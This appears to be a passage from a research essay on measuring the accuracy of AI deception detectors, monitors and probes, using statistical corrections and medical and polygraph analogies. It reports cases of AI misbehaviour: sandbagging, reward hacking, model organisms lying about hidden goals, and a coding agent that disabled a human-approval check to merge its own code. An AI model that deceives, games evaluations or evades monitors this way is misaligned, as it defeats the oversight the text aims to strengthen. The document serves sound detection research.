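Researchers already use the correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On a sample with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct GPT-5.4's judgements on 65,704 pairs. This assumes that the error rates were the same throughout, as stated in the paper.

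The correction is unreliable when deception is rare. Suppose one output in 1,000 is deceptive, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 5.085% of them. If researchers measure the specificity as 95.5%, half a point too high, they will estimate the base rate as 0.68%, nearly seven times the true figure. If they measure it as 94.5%, the estimate will be negative. They would need about 7,300 honest examples to measure the specificity to within half a point. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also finds that false positives cause most of the error for rare violations. It adds that the correction goes wrong if the judge errs more often on high-risk content than on the examples used to measure its error rates.

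The formula also becomes unstable when a judge is barely better than chance, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If a judge flags 40% of deceptive outputs and 35% of honest ones, the formula divides by 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged becomes an error of 20 points in the estimated base rate. No correction can help when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a batch in a test of agents that carry out transactions. The judge had low sensitivity, so the lack of flags gave almost no information about the number of defects.

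### Estimating errors without correct labels

A latent class model estimates the error rates of several tests when nobody knows the truth for any example. It treats the truth as an unobserved variable and finds the base rates and error rates that best explain how often the tests agree. Hui and Walter's version uses two tests on two populations. Each population supplies three separate frequencies (both tests positive, only the first positive, only the second positive), which gives six frequencies for estimating six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two base rates. With three tests, one population is enough, according to a condition given in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*.

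Researchers could run a probe and a monitor on two collections of transcripts in the same way. They would have to assume that the collections have different base rates, that each detector has the same error rates in both, and that the two detectors' errors are independent given a transcript's true label. Equal error rates are doubtful if one collection contains more blatant lies than the other. Independence is also doubtful. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that it often fails because tests work in similar ways or all do worse on mild cases. A probe and a monitor use different evidence, but both might miss the subtlest lies.

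Adding more language-model judges doesn't solve this. If three judges each caught 90% of lies but always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every example, and an analysis that assumed independent errors would estimate their accuracy at 100%. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested this assumption on repeated ratings by the same language model and found that it failed for every model and prompt. On a balanced set of examples, ten ratings gave only as much information as one to two independent ones, and the usual analysis underestimated the error rates.

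Different models may also share mistakes, since developers train them on overlapping data and sometimes on each other's outputs. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) therefore allows any degree of dependence between judges, but this means that their answers only set bounds on the error rates. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) instead tries to model the dependence, which can give a more definite answer if the statistical model describes it correctly.

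### When the label and the detector use the same evidence

Cooney and colleagues' model organisms are the clearest example of this problem in deception research. The researchers built 13 of them, with seven types of hidden behaviour, and trained them to reason openly about the behaviour while denying it in their answers. To verify that an answer was a lie, they looked for the contrary belief in the chain of thought, and they removed answers where the reasoning showed no clear sign of it. They then tested four detectors, one of which was a judge that reads the chain of thought:

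| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | The reasoning and the answer | 0.82 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations during a follow-up question | 0.65 |
| Apollo's type of probe | Activations during the answer | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 0.50 |

The researchers attribute the judge's lead partly to their verification method. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and in 60 cases its reasoning reveals what it actually believes. A judge catches 90% of those 60 and 20% of the other 40, or 62 lies in total. If researchers discard the 40 as unverifiable, the same judge's measured sensitivity rises from 62% to 90%, because the discarded lies include most of those it would miss.

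The result is not just an artefact, however, because the judge evidently gets real information from the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues also tested the judge on prompted lies about trivia, where the labels did not depend on the chain of thought. Its balanced accuracy was at least 0.85 on all but one of the models that reason before answering, and 0.95 and 0.97 on the two models from which they made the organisms. On four older models that write no chain of thought, it was between 0.52 and 0.60. The 0.82 can't show how well the judge would do on a model that lies without writing down what it believes.

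This verification does not obviously disadvantage the other detectors, so it is a less likely explanation for their low scores. If anything, it should have made the labels more reliable for them too.

Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in any test of this kind. Researchers can prove that a model is lying only by detecting the lie somehow, so a verified test set contains only lies that at least one method can detect. Verifying lies with evidence that the tested detector doesn't see, such as the gendered translations, can reduce the problem, but a lie that leaves no evidence will still be missing from the test set. Smith and colleagues accept the chain of thought as a sound source of labels for current models, but warn that later models may deceive without putting it into words.

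Hopkins and colleagues' results may have a milder form of the same bias. Qwen3-235B performed almost perfectly as a prompted monitor, but GPT-5 had assigned the labels by reading the same transcripts, and some of the monitor prompts contained the definitions of lying that GPT-5 had used. Unlike the monitor, GPT-5 also had background data such as the correct answers. Still, a monitor that reads the same text and applies the same definitions will probably share some of GPT-5's mistakes, which would count as successes when scored against its labels.

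### Different checks for lies and honest answers

Many datasets confirm lies by one method and honesty by another. Hopkins and colleagues report that they treated an answer as a candidate lie if it contradicted what the model said in a neutral conversation, and that GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates. An answer that agreed with the neutral one but left out something important would not become a candidate, even though they told GPT-5 to count deliberate omissions and half-truths as lies. A detector that flagged such an answer would be scored as raising a false alarm.

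The bias can be worse when researchers assume an answer is honest because the prompt asked for honesty. In Jayabahu's game, a Llama model lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction. Suppose researchers labelled every answer given under that instruction honest, and used a judge to confirm the lies told under the deceptive instruction. A perfect lie detector would then appear to have a false positive rate of 11.8%. A detector that only recognised which instruction the model had been given would appear to make no mistakes, so it would score higher than the perfect one.

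In medical differential verification, the test result influences which reference standard a patient gets. Here, the prompt determines how an answer is labelled, before any detector scores it. If the detector responds to the prompt, its score correlates with the method of labelling, as in the medical case.

### Traces of the labeller

The people who write and label examples have individual habits that a classifier can learn. Geva, Goldberg and Berant showed this in 2019 for datasets of questions and sentences written by paid crowdworkers. Their models did better when the input identified the writer of each example, and often did worse on examples by writers absent from the training data. A random split would hide this weakness, as it does with shortcuts based on the dataset.

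Language models now do much of this work, and they may leave traces in the data too. Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to edit the transcripts on which they trained their model organisms, and they used the closely related GPT-5.5 Pro as the chain-of-thought judge. The edits were minor, but they may have made the organisms' reasoning a little easier for that judge to follow. A judge from another developer would be a useful comparison.

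The choice of labeller can also change the labels substantially. Hopkins and colleagues compared five judge models before choosing GPT-5. On unfaithful explanations, Claude Opus 4 agreed with the majority of the five every time, GPT-5 agreed 85% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 only 60%. A detector trained and tested on Sonnet's labels could score well and still disagree with most of the other judges about which explanations were lies.

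## What can be known when mostly flagged outputs are checked?

People who review real AI traffic can't read all of it, so they mostly read what a detector has flagged. They learn how many of the flags are correct, but very little about how much misbehaviour the detector misses. Doctors have the same problem when they perform a biopsy only after a positive test. This causes partial verification bias, which researchers often overlook. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

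### One hundred thousand transcripts

Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 transcripts and flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers read all the flagged transcripts, and also a random 990 of the 99,000 unflagged ones:

| | Bad | Harmless | Not reviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 800 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | 5 | 985 | 98,010 | 99,000 |

The reviewers read every flagged transcript but only one in 100 of the others, so counting only the reviewed transcripts gives badly wrong estimates of the monitor's accuracy. That count puts sensitivity at 200/205, or 97.6%, and specificity at 985/1,785, or 55.2%. Each unflagged transcript they read represents 100, so the monitor missed about 500 bad transcripts and correctly passed about 98,500 harmless ones. It therefore misses most misbehaviour, with a sensitivity of about 200/700, or 28.6%, and rarely flags harmless work, with a specificity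 of about 98,500/99,300, or 99.2%.

Begg and Greenes published the general form of this correction in 1983. It starts from Bayes' theorem:

P(flagged | bad) = P(flagged) × P(bad | flagged) / [P(flagged) × P(bad | flagged) + P(unflagged) × P(bad | unflagged)]

The researchers know how many transcripts the monitor flagged. They don't know what share of each group is bad, but they can estimate it from the reviewed transcripts if these are typical of their group. Let F and U be the numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts, and p and q the shares of reviewed transcripts in each group that are bad. Then

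corrected sensitivity = F × p / (F × p + U × q)

corrected specificity = U × (1 − q) / [U × (1 − q) + F × (1 − p)]

Here F × p is 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 and U × q is 99,000 × 5/990 = 500, which gives 28.6% and 99.2% again. The formulas also work if the reviewers read only a sample of the flagged transcripts. The share of correct flags is 20% and needs no correction.

If no unflagged transcripts are reviewed, q is unknown and the sensitivity could be anything from 0.2% to 100%. The specificity is much less uncertain as long as misbehaviour is rare. Even if 5% of the unflagged transcripts were bad, the specificity would still be 99.2%.

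Medical studies show the same pattern. *Verification bias* (O'Sullivan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) cites an analysis of a stool test for bowel cancer. Doctors usually follow up this test with a colonoscopy only if it is positive. The pooled sensitivity was 70% in studies with verification bias and 36% in studies without it, and the specificity was 88% and 96%, respectively.

### How much can five cases show?

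The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the number of bad transcripts in the random sample, which was five. It would have been 33% with four and 25% with six. A 95% confidence interval for the number of missed transcripts is about 160 to 1,170, which puts the sensitivity between roughly 15% and 55%. The specificity stays at about 99.2% across this range.

If the reviewers had found no bad transcripts in the sample, the formula would give a sensitivity of 100%, but the 95% interval would extend down to 35%. If the monitor had missed K bad transcripts, the chance that a random 1% sample contained none of them would be about 0.99^K. For K = 366 that is 2.5%, so the interval includes up to 366 missed transcripts, which would make the sensitivity 200/566. To show that the sensitivity was at least 90%, the reviewers would have to read nearly 15,000 unflagged transcripts without finding a bad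 one.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates this weakness with a hypothetical cancer scan. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and doctors biopsy 75 of those and 40 of the other 400. If five of the 40 have cancer, the corrected sensitivity is 57%. If two do, it is 77%, and if only one does, it is 87%, so a single patient can change the result by ten percentage points.

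The AUROC is unstable for the same reason. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people with a true AUROC of 0.75, where about 10% had their diagnosis checked, mostly those with high test results. The corrected AUROC was right on average, but 95% of the estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. They note that a fully checked study of only 100 people would be about as precise.

The correction works better when there are more missed cases to count. In a study of heart scans with 32 known misses, the corrected sensitivity was 65%, and it would have changed only to 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40. A study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer had no known misses and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one miss would have reduced it to 70%.

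### When reviewers have reasons for their choices

The Begg-Greenes correction assumes that the chance of review depends only on whether the detector flagged the transcript. Some versions also allow for other recorded information, such as transcript length or task type. But de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that nobody can test this assumption with the available data, because the information that would contradict it is missing. The assumption is true by design when transcripts are selected for review at random.

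Suppose users complained about 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts. Reviewers read half of the 1,000 and find that 50 are bad, then read 1% of the other 98,000 and find four more. If the researchers don't record the complaints, they will treat the 1,480 transcripts that were read as typical of all unflagged ones. Since 54 of the 1,480 were bad, they will estimate that the monitor missed about 3,600 bad transcripts and that its sensitivity is 5%.

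With a record of the complaints, they can use inverse-probability weighting, which counts each reviewed transcript as one divided by its chance of review:

estimated number missed = 50 × (1/0.5) + 4 × (1/0.01) = 100 + 400 = 500

The sensitivity is then 28.6%, as before. This method works with any review probabilities, as long as the researchers know them and none is zero. Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable, because one bad transcript with a 1-in-1,000 chance of review would count as 1,000.

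Multiple imputation fills in the missing labels instead. A statistical model learns from the reviewed transcripts how likely each unreviewed one is to be bad, given its score and everything else on record. The researchers then draw a label for every unreviewed transcript at random according to these probabilities, calculate the sensitivity, and repeat the whole process many times. The final estimate is the average. Its variance has two parts:

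total variance = W + (1 + 1/M) × B

W is the average variance within the completed datasets, B is the variance of the results between datasets, and M is the number of datasets. B measures the uncertainty that comes from the missing labels, which would be hidden if they were filled in only once.

If reviewers chose transcripts using information that nobody recorded, neither method is enough. Researchers can run a sensitivity analysis (unrelated to a detector's sensitivity), which recalculates the result under different assumptions. Suppose the reviewers who picked the 990 unflagged transcripts were twice as likely to pick a bad one as a harmless one, perhaps because something in it looked odd. The monitor would have missed about 250 bad transcripts, and its sensitivity would be 44%. If they were half as likely to pick a bad one, perhaps because they preferred short transcripts and agents misbehaved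 mostly in long ones, the sensitivity would be 17%.

Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, compare several methods on real data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 also had an angiogram to check for narrowed arteries. These were 427 of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan and 44 of the 1,265 with a negative one. Five of those 44 had the disease.

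| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Checked patients only | 97.5% | 14.4% |
| Begg-Greenes | 81.9% | 59.2% |
| Multiple imputation | 80.3% | 58.7% |
| Model in which the disease itself affects who is checked | 71.2% | 64.4% |

The second and third methods agree closely because they make the same assumption about why doctors checked some patients and not others. The last method drops that assumption, which could be wrong if, for example, doctors noticed signs of disease that are not in the data. It raises the estimated share of correct positive results from 46% to 66%. The data can't show which method is right, so the uncertainty about the true sensitivity is wider than any single confidence interval.

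### Which transcripts should reviewers read?

Hospitals face a similar problem when they use algorithms to find patients with a particular condition in electronic records. The algorithm classifies everyone, but someone has to read a patient's full chart to find out whether the classification is right. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading the charts of all the flagged patients and a random sample of the others, then weighting the sample as in the example above. In the paper's simulations, counting only the reviewed patients overstated sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average and understated specificity by 38. Weighting removed nearly all of this bias.

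The researchers choose the sample size in advance. They use the algorithm's own probabilities to make a first guess at how many cases it misses, calculate how wide the confidence interval would be for each possible sample size, and take the smallest sample that is precise enough. For the monitor above, estimating the sensitivity to within about ten percentage points would take roughly 3,000 unflagged transcripts instead of 990.

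Tang and colleagues tested the method on an algorithm for detecting recurrent breast cancer. They had reviewed every patient's chart, so they could compare estimates from smaller samples with the true detection rate. Within three years of diagnosis, cancer had returned in 108 of 2,503 patients, and the algorithm detected 63% of these cases. They drew 500 samples of 125 unflagged patients each. The estimates averaged 66%, but most fell anywhere from 45% to 87%, because a sample of that size would contain only about two of the 40 missed cases.

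A random sample spends most of the reviewers' time on transcripts that are almost certainly harmless. An alternative is to divide the unflagged transcripts into groups by score and read more from the groups where misses are likely. The best division, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group a share of the reviews in proportion to

N × √(r × (1 − r))

where N is the size of the group and r is the share of it that is bad. Suppose 9,000 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts scored just below the threshold and contain 400 of the 500 misses. The rule would assign about 380 of the 990 reviews to this group, even though it makes up only a tenth of the transcripts. The standard error of the estimated number of misses would fall from about 220 to 150, as it would if the reviewers had read about twice as many transcripts chosen at random.

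Because r is unknown in advance, Tang and colleagues estimate it from a small random pilot sample and switch to the new allocation only if they expect a worthwhile gain. Errors fell by only about 4% in simulations where the score strongly predicted the misses, and the cancer data showed no consistent improvement. Pilot samples would be even less informative for rare misbehaviour, because if one in 200 unflagged transcripts is bad, a pilot of 75 will usually contain none.

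Reviewers should also keep reading some of the transcripts with the lowest scores. If a detector cannot detect one kind of deception, examples of it may score as low as honest work, and reviewers who read only borderline cases would never find them. Tang and colleagues' design requires every case to have a known, nonzero chance of being reviewed.

Using several detectors can reduce misses but doesn't remove the need for a random sample. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening* examines a prostate cancer study in which participants had a biopsy only if a scan or a blood test was positive. Correcting for the missing biopsies raised the specificity of all the tests but barely changed their sensitivity. The small change in sensitivity is only partly reassuring, because a cancer that every test missed would not appear in the data.

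### Prostate cancer and the PSA test

The blood test in that study measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate releases. Doctors have typically recommended a biopsy only to men with a PSA level above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre (ng/ml), so they know little about how many men with lower levels have cancer.

Punglia and colleagues (2003) tried to correct for this with data from 6,691 men, of whom 705 had a biopsy. They reported a corrected AUROC of 0.86 for men under 60. Cronin and Vickers noticed that this figure relied on finding no cancer among the younger men with a PSA level below 0.9. They estimate that a single cancer there would have lowered the AUROC to 0.78.

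A later trial largely avoided the problem by recommending a biopsy after seven years to every man who had not had a cancer diagnosis, whatever his PSA level. *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* reports that a threshold of 4.1 ng/ml had a sensitivity of only 20.5% and a specificity of 93.8%. Lowering the threshold to 1.1 raised the sensitivity to 83.4% but cut the specificity to 38.9%. The AUROC was 0.70 for men under 70. The earlier estimate may still be right, because the trial admitted only men whose PSA level was 3.0 or lower at the start, and so had fewer of the clear-cut cases that make a test look good.

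Waiting for missed cases to come to light is a poor substitute for checking. *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* used data from a screening programme, where a missed cancer became known only if it caused symptoms before the next test. Counting only these misses gave a sensitivity of 86.3% at 4 ng/ml. Including an estimate of the missed cancers that had caused no symptoms lowered the sensitivity to 55.4%. An AI company that learns of misses only from complaints would have the same problem, because successful deception rarely leads to a complaint.

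Finding more cases isn't always useful, however. In an editorial on Punglia's study, Schröder and Kranse agreed that uncorrected PSA figures can mislead. But as CAP Today reports, they found the results hard to apply, because lowering the threshold would increase overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Reviewers of AI transcripts can partly avoid this difficulty by recording how serious each missed case is, since missing 500 trivial exaggerations is much less worrying than missing 500 acts of sabotage.

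### Polygraphs and confessions

To study how accurate polygraphs are in real criminal cases, researchers need to know who was guilty, and they have often relied on confessions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) criticises this practice because it leaves out every case without a confession. The polygraph result can also affect whether a suspect confesses and where the police look next. The council concludes that the practice probably makes polygraphs seem more accurate than they are.

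The effect could be large. Suppose a polygraph is no better than a coin toss, so 50 of 100 guilty suspects fail it and 50 pass. The police press those who failed, and 20 confess. They send the others home, and none confess. All 20 confirmed liars failed the test, so its measured sensitivity is 100%, although its true sensitivity is 50%.

There is some evidence that the effect is small in practice. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, analysed 3,349 US Army examinations in which the truth later became known. They found no significant difference in polygraph results between guilty suspects who confessed and those whom investigators caught by other means. The comparison is useful, but it excludes guilty suspects who were never caught. If investigators dropped suspects who passed the test, the guilty ones among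 them would be missing from both groups.

Only 57 of the 194 polygraph studies the council reviewed met its minimum standards and had usable data on accuracy. In the field studies it recommends, researchers would establish the truth the same way for everyone, regardless of the test result. An AI company can help ensure this by hiding a detector's scores from the people who review the transcripts.

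### How evaluators have reviewed AI transcripts

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) is one of the largest public collections of reviewed agent transcripts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, built it to test its own monitors. The dataset contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. The main behaviours it covers are sandbagging and reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work.

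METR found the unprompted examples by looking for suspiciously unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using models to help classify transcripts, rather than by drawing a random sample. People reviewed every example of reward hacking before METR included it. The search could easily have missed reward hacking in transcripts that had ordinary scores and contained none of these words. METR also looked for natural sandbagging but found no severe cases, so it prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce examples.

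These are the counts:

| Group | Transcripts | Reviewed by people? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted misbehaviour | 1,505 | Yes |
| Unprompted transcripts with a behaviour of interest | 171 | Yes |
| Confirmed benign | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | No |

METR expects about 6% of the labels in the last group to be wrong, based on the transcripts people reviewed. That would be about 490 transcripts, nearly three times the 171 confirmed unprompted examples. If all 490 contained a behaviour of interest, METR's search would have found only about a quarter of the total. This is a rough estimate, because many of the missed behaviours could be minor, such as solving a puzzle by brute force. METR also lists how transcripts were chosen for review as one of the biases in its data, so the 6% may not apply to the unreviewed transcripts.

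METR warns that the frequency of labels in the dataset is not a meaningful estimate of how often agents misbehave. But it tested its monitors only on transcripts that people had reviewed, which excluded about 490 doubtful labels. The best monitors had AUROCs of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, and caught 80% to 90% of the bad transcripts at a false positive rate of 5%. The 1,014 benign transcripts are enough to measure that false positive rate fairly precisely. The sensitivity is less certain to apply elsewhere, because it was measured on reward hacking that METR's search could find and sandbagging that its prompts produced, and METR calls many of the prompted examples obvious.

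All the prompted sandbagging in MALT comes from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a detector trained on the dataset could learn to recognise that model rather than sandbagging, much as Lin and colleagues' text classifiers recognised the model that wrote each text. Claude often mentioned in its reasoning that it had been told to sabotage the task, which a detector could also have used as a shortcut, so METR had a second model delete these remarks. METR ran all the other reasoning through the same editing process so that signs of editing would not reveal the label.

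*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* comes closer to a survey of real use. It used a language-model judge to check all 8,600 coding sessions in its sample, some from a public dataset and some from the researchers' own work. The judge checked for overselling, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, where an agent weakens a check on its work without permission. In one session, the agent switched off the rule that a person must approve changes, merged its own code, and switched the rule back on. The study found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

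Scoring every session avoids the bias of a keyword search, but the later checks focused on sessions the judge had flagged as severe. The researchers first ran the judge on 100 random sessions and revised its instructions after checking the severe flags. They then had a second model argue against each severe flag and reviewed the disagreements. This should have removed many false alarms, which was their stated aim, but it would not reveal severe cases that the judge had not flagged. They also compared the judge with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts, which could reveal some misses. But if severe cases are as rare as the study suggests, 100 random sessions would contain only about two of each kind.

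Suppose all the severe flags for monitor evasion, 190 in every 10,000 sessions, are correct. If the judge also missed a severe case in 1% of the remaining sessions, there would be about 98 more, so the true rate would be 2.9% and the judge's sensitivity 66%. Finding no severe cases in a random sample of 300 unflagged sessions would make it unlikely that more than 1% of unflagged sessions contain one. The researchers could also use the judge's own label for "tough calls" to decide where to read more.

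### What production monitoring and incident reports can show

Companies such as OpenAI also run deception monitors on production traffic. The rate of flags can be converted into a rate of deception with this formula:

base rate = share of traffic flagged × share of flags that are correct / sensitivity

For the monitor that flagged 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts, the estimated prevalence is 1% × 20% / 28.6%, or 0.7%. Reviewers can find the 20% precision by checking the flagged transcripts, but they can find the 28.6% sensitivity only by also checking unflagged ones. Sensitivity measured on a separate test set may not apply, because of spectrum bias.

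The same problem affects comparisons between models. Suppose a monitor flags 4% of an older model's answers and 2% of a newer one's, and the same share of flags is correct for both. The newer model may deceive half as often, or it may deceive just as often in ways the monitor is half as likely to catch. Checking a random sample of unflagged answers from each model could distinguish these explanations.

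Incident reviews, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, can prove from a single confirmed case that an agent is capable of a kind of misconduct, and a detailed review can show which safeguards failed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* mentions a case in which an internal OpenAI agent hacked the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. But a list of incidents starts from conduct that somebody noticed, so it gives only a minimum number of cases. It can support a rate only if investigators also know how many runs they searched and how many cases the search would miss. A rising count could mean that agents are behaving worse or that companies are looking harder.

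### When flagged cases train the next detector

If developers use the transcripts that reviewers have confirmed as bad to train a better detector, it can miss the same kinds of cases as the first. Suppose agents produce 500 blatant and 500 subtle cases of deception. The first detector catches 90% of the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones, so reviewers confirm 450 blatant and 50 subtle cases. Subtle deception makes up half of all cases but only a tenth of those in the new training data.

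The developers train a second detector, which catches 95% of blatant cases but still only 10% of subtle ones. If they test it on more cases that the first detector flagged, they will measure a sensitivity of about 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10% = 86.5%, while its true sensitivity is 52.5%. The measured figure would probably be even higher in practice, because the few subtle cases the first detector caught are likely to be the more obvious ones.

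The damage is greater if the developers also treat all unflagged transcripts as harmless. The 450 subtle cases that the first detector missed then enter the training data labelled harmless, alongside only 50 correctly labelled ones, so the second detector learns that signs of subtle deception usually mean honest work. A detector that caught some of the 450 would appear to raise false alarms, so the developers might reject it.

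The researchers revised the instructions for the coding-session judge mainly in response to severe flags, which is a mild form of this process. Each revision could make the judge less likely to flag a session, but few of the checks could help it detect cases it had missed.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by having reviewers label randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, adding these to the training data, and keeping a separate random sample for testing. Few of the unflagged transcripts will be bad, but those few are the ones the old detector missed.

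Evaluators can learn whether a new detector is more sensitive than an old one without knowing how many bad transcripts both miss. They run the two on the same traffic and review every transcript that either one flags. If the old detector catches 200 bad transcripts and the new one catches 260, the new one is 1.3 times as sensitive on that traffic, regardless of how many both missed. Sensitivity could have risen from 70% to 91% or from 10% to 13%, and evaluators can only find out which by reviewing transcripts that neither detector flagged.

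## How can a study of a detector avoid these biases?

The strongest evidence that careful data collection helps comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They built a training set called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) that rules out many of the shortcuts earlier probes could have used. They then trained probes on it and tested them on very different material.

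### A dataset with fewer shortcuts

FIBS contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or format, such as trivia questions, social deception games, or reports on what a software tool returned. The target condition is a knowing falsehood. In nearly all the transcripts, the false answer contradicts either something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the same label works for any competent model.

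The researchers made about three-quarters of the transcripts by taking an exchange in which the assistant was honest or deceptive and adding a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a final answer. The label describes only the final answer. An honest exchange can lead to a false retraction, and a deceptive one to an honest confession, so a probe can't get the label from the earlier conversation alone. In 39,250 transcripts the final answer is a stock phrase such as "Yes, I was being straight with you", which is true after an honest exchange and false after a deceptive one, so a probe can't get the label from the words of the answer alone either.

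Exactly half the transcripts in every family contain a falsehood, so a probe cannot predict the label better than chance by recognising the family. Within each family, the researchers also removed transcripts until the length of the answer and the number of messages only weakly predicted the label. They mixed off-policy transcripts in with models' own lies, which makes the origin of the text a weak predictor too.

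The researchers started with 455,899 candidate transcripts. Four inexpensive language models judged most of these, and the researchers kept a transcript only if all four agreed with its label. That left 208,145, and balancing removed about 45,000 more. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, then judged a random sample from each family. The researchers estimate from its disagreements with the labels that 0.74% of the labels are wrong (95% interval 0.57% to 0.99%).

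This figure measures agreement among language models, not agreement with people. For some families, the researchers had also revised the judges' instructions to settle unclear cases as Fable had. If Fable and the four judges make the same mistakes, the true error rate is higher than the figure suggests.

The FIBS transcripts probably still contain one clue that a detector could use instead of deception. To get most of the false answers, the researchers gave a model a hidden instruction to deceive and then deleted the instruction from the transcript. They did much the same for honest confessions, but not for honest answers that followed an honest exchange. If all the false answers and half the honest ones came from hidden instructions, a classifier that only recognised instructed writing would have an AUROC of 0.75. This clue may have helped the best probe reach 0.998 on held-out FIBS transcripts.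 It can't explain success on the tests below, where models wrote their own answers and nobody deleted an instruction afterwards.

### The same denial, true and false

The probes use a contrast score to reduce the influence of the setting. After the answer under test, the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and write the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No":

contrast score = probe's score for "Yes" − probe's score for "No"

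If the original answer was a lie, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is a confession, so the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" should be high, whereas it should be low if the answer was honest. Suppose that a fictional setting adds 3 to every score. For an honest answer, the score for "Yes" might rise from −2 to 1 and the score for "No" from 2 to 5. The "Yes" score alone might now cause a false alarm, but the difference is still −4. The subtraction removes only effects that are equal for both replies.

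One test used two model organisms that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so only its denials were lies. The researchers removed the chain of thought, which left nothing in the text to show which model was lying. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials.

A text classifier could not do this. However, all the lies came from one organism and all the honest denials from the other, so the result could partly reflect a difference between the two models. A second comparison avoids this problem by using only the lying organism. It steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. For free users, it behaves like the original model. The researchers compared its denials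 of this goal with its honest denials of other goals. For enterprise customers, the probe's AUROC was 0.997. For free users, where the organism's denials of the goal should be true, the probe flagged only 2% of them.

However, the AUROC for free users was 0.745, while that of a pure lie detector should be close to 0.5. The probe gave higher scores to denials about Bird Labs than to other honest denials. The topic, or some trace of the training, therefore seems to affect the score, though not enough to cause many false alarms at that threshold.

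These are the results for all eight organisms, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues:

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Lies caught at a 2% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs to enterprise customers | 1.00 | 94% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% |
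| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% |
| Gets maths wrong in English but not in Spanish | 0.63 | 5% |

The probe ranks most of these lies well, but at a strict threshold it misses more than half of them for six of the eight organisms. The researchers also tried a simpler method, asking each organism whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". The median AUROC was 0.91 for both methods.

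Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the maths organism does not really believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks about it without any lead-up. To test this, they put a maths question and the organism's own wrong answer earlier in the conversation, and the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The rise fits their explanation, but every lie in this version followed a visible example of the hidden behaviour, whereas the honest denials followed answers on other subjects. A probe that had learned from FIBS to detect earlier false answers could therefore have reacted to the wrong sum instead. Putting a wrong sum before the honest denials as well would help to tell the two explanations apart.

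The "Did you lie?" probe from the earlier study had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the seven shared organisms. The best FIBS design, a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last two turns, reached 0.94 on a similar comparison. Simple linear probes trained on FIBS had medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer, so at least 0.08 of the improvement seems to come from the larger probe. The training data can account for at most about 0.11, and the two studies also used different honest answers, which could explain some of the difference.

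### Agents with a hidden task

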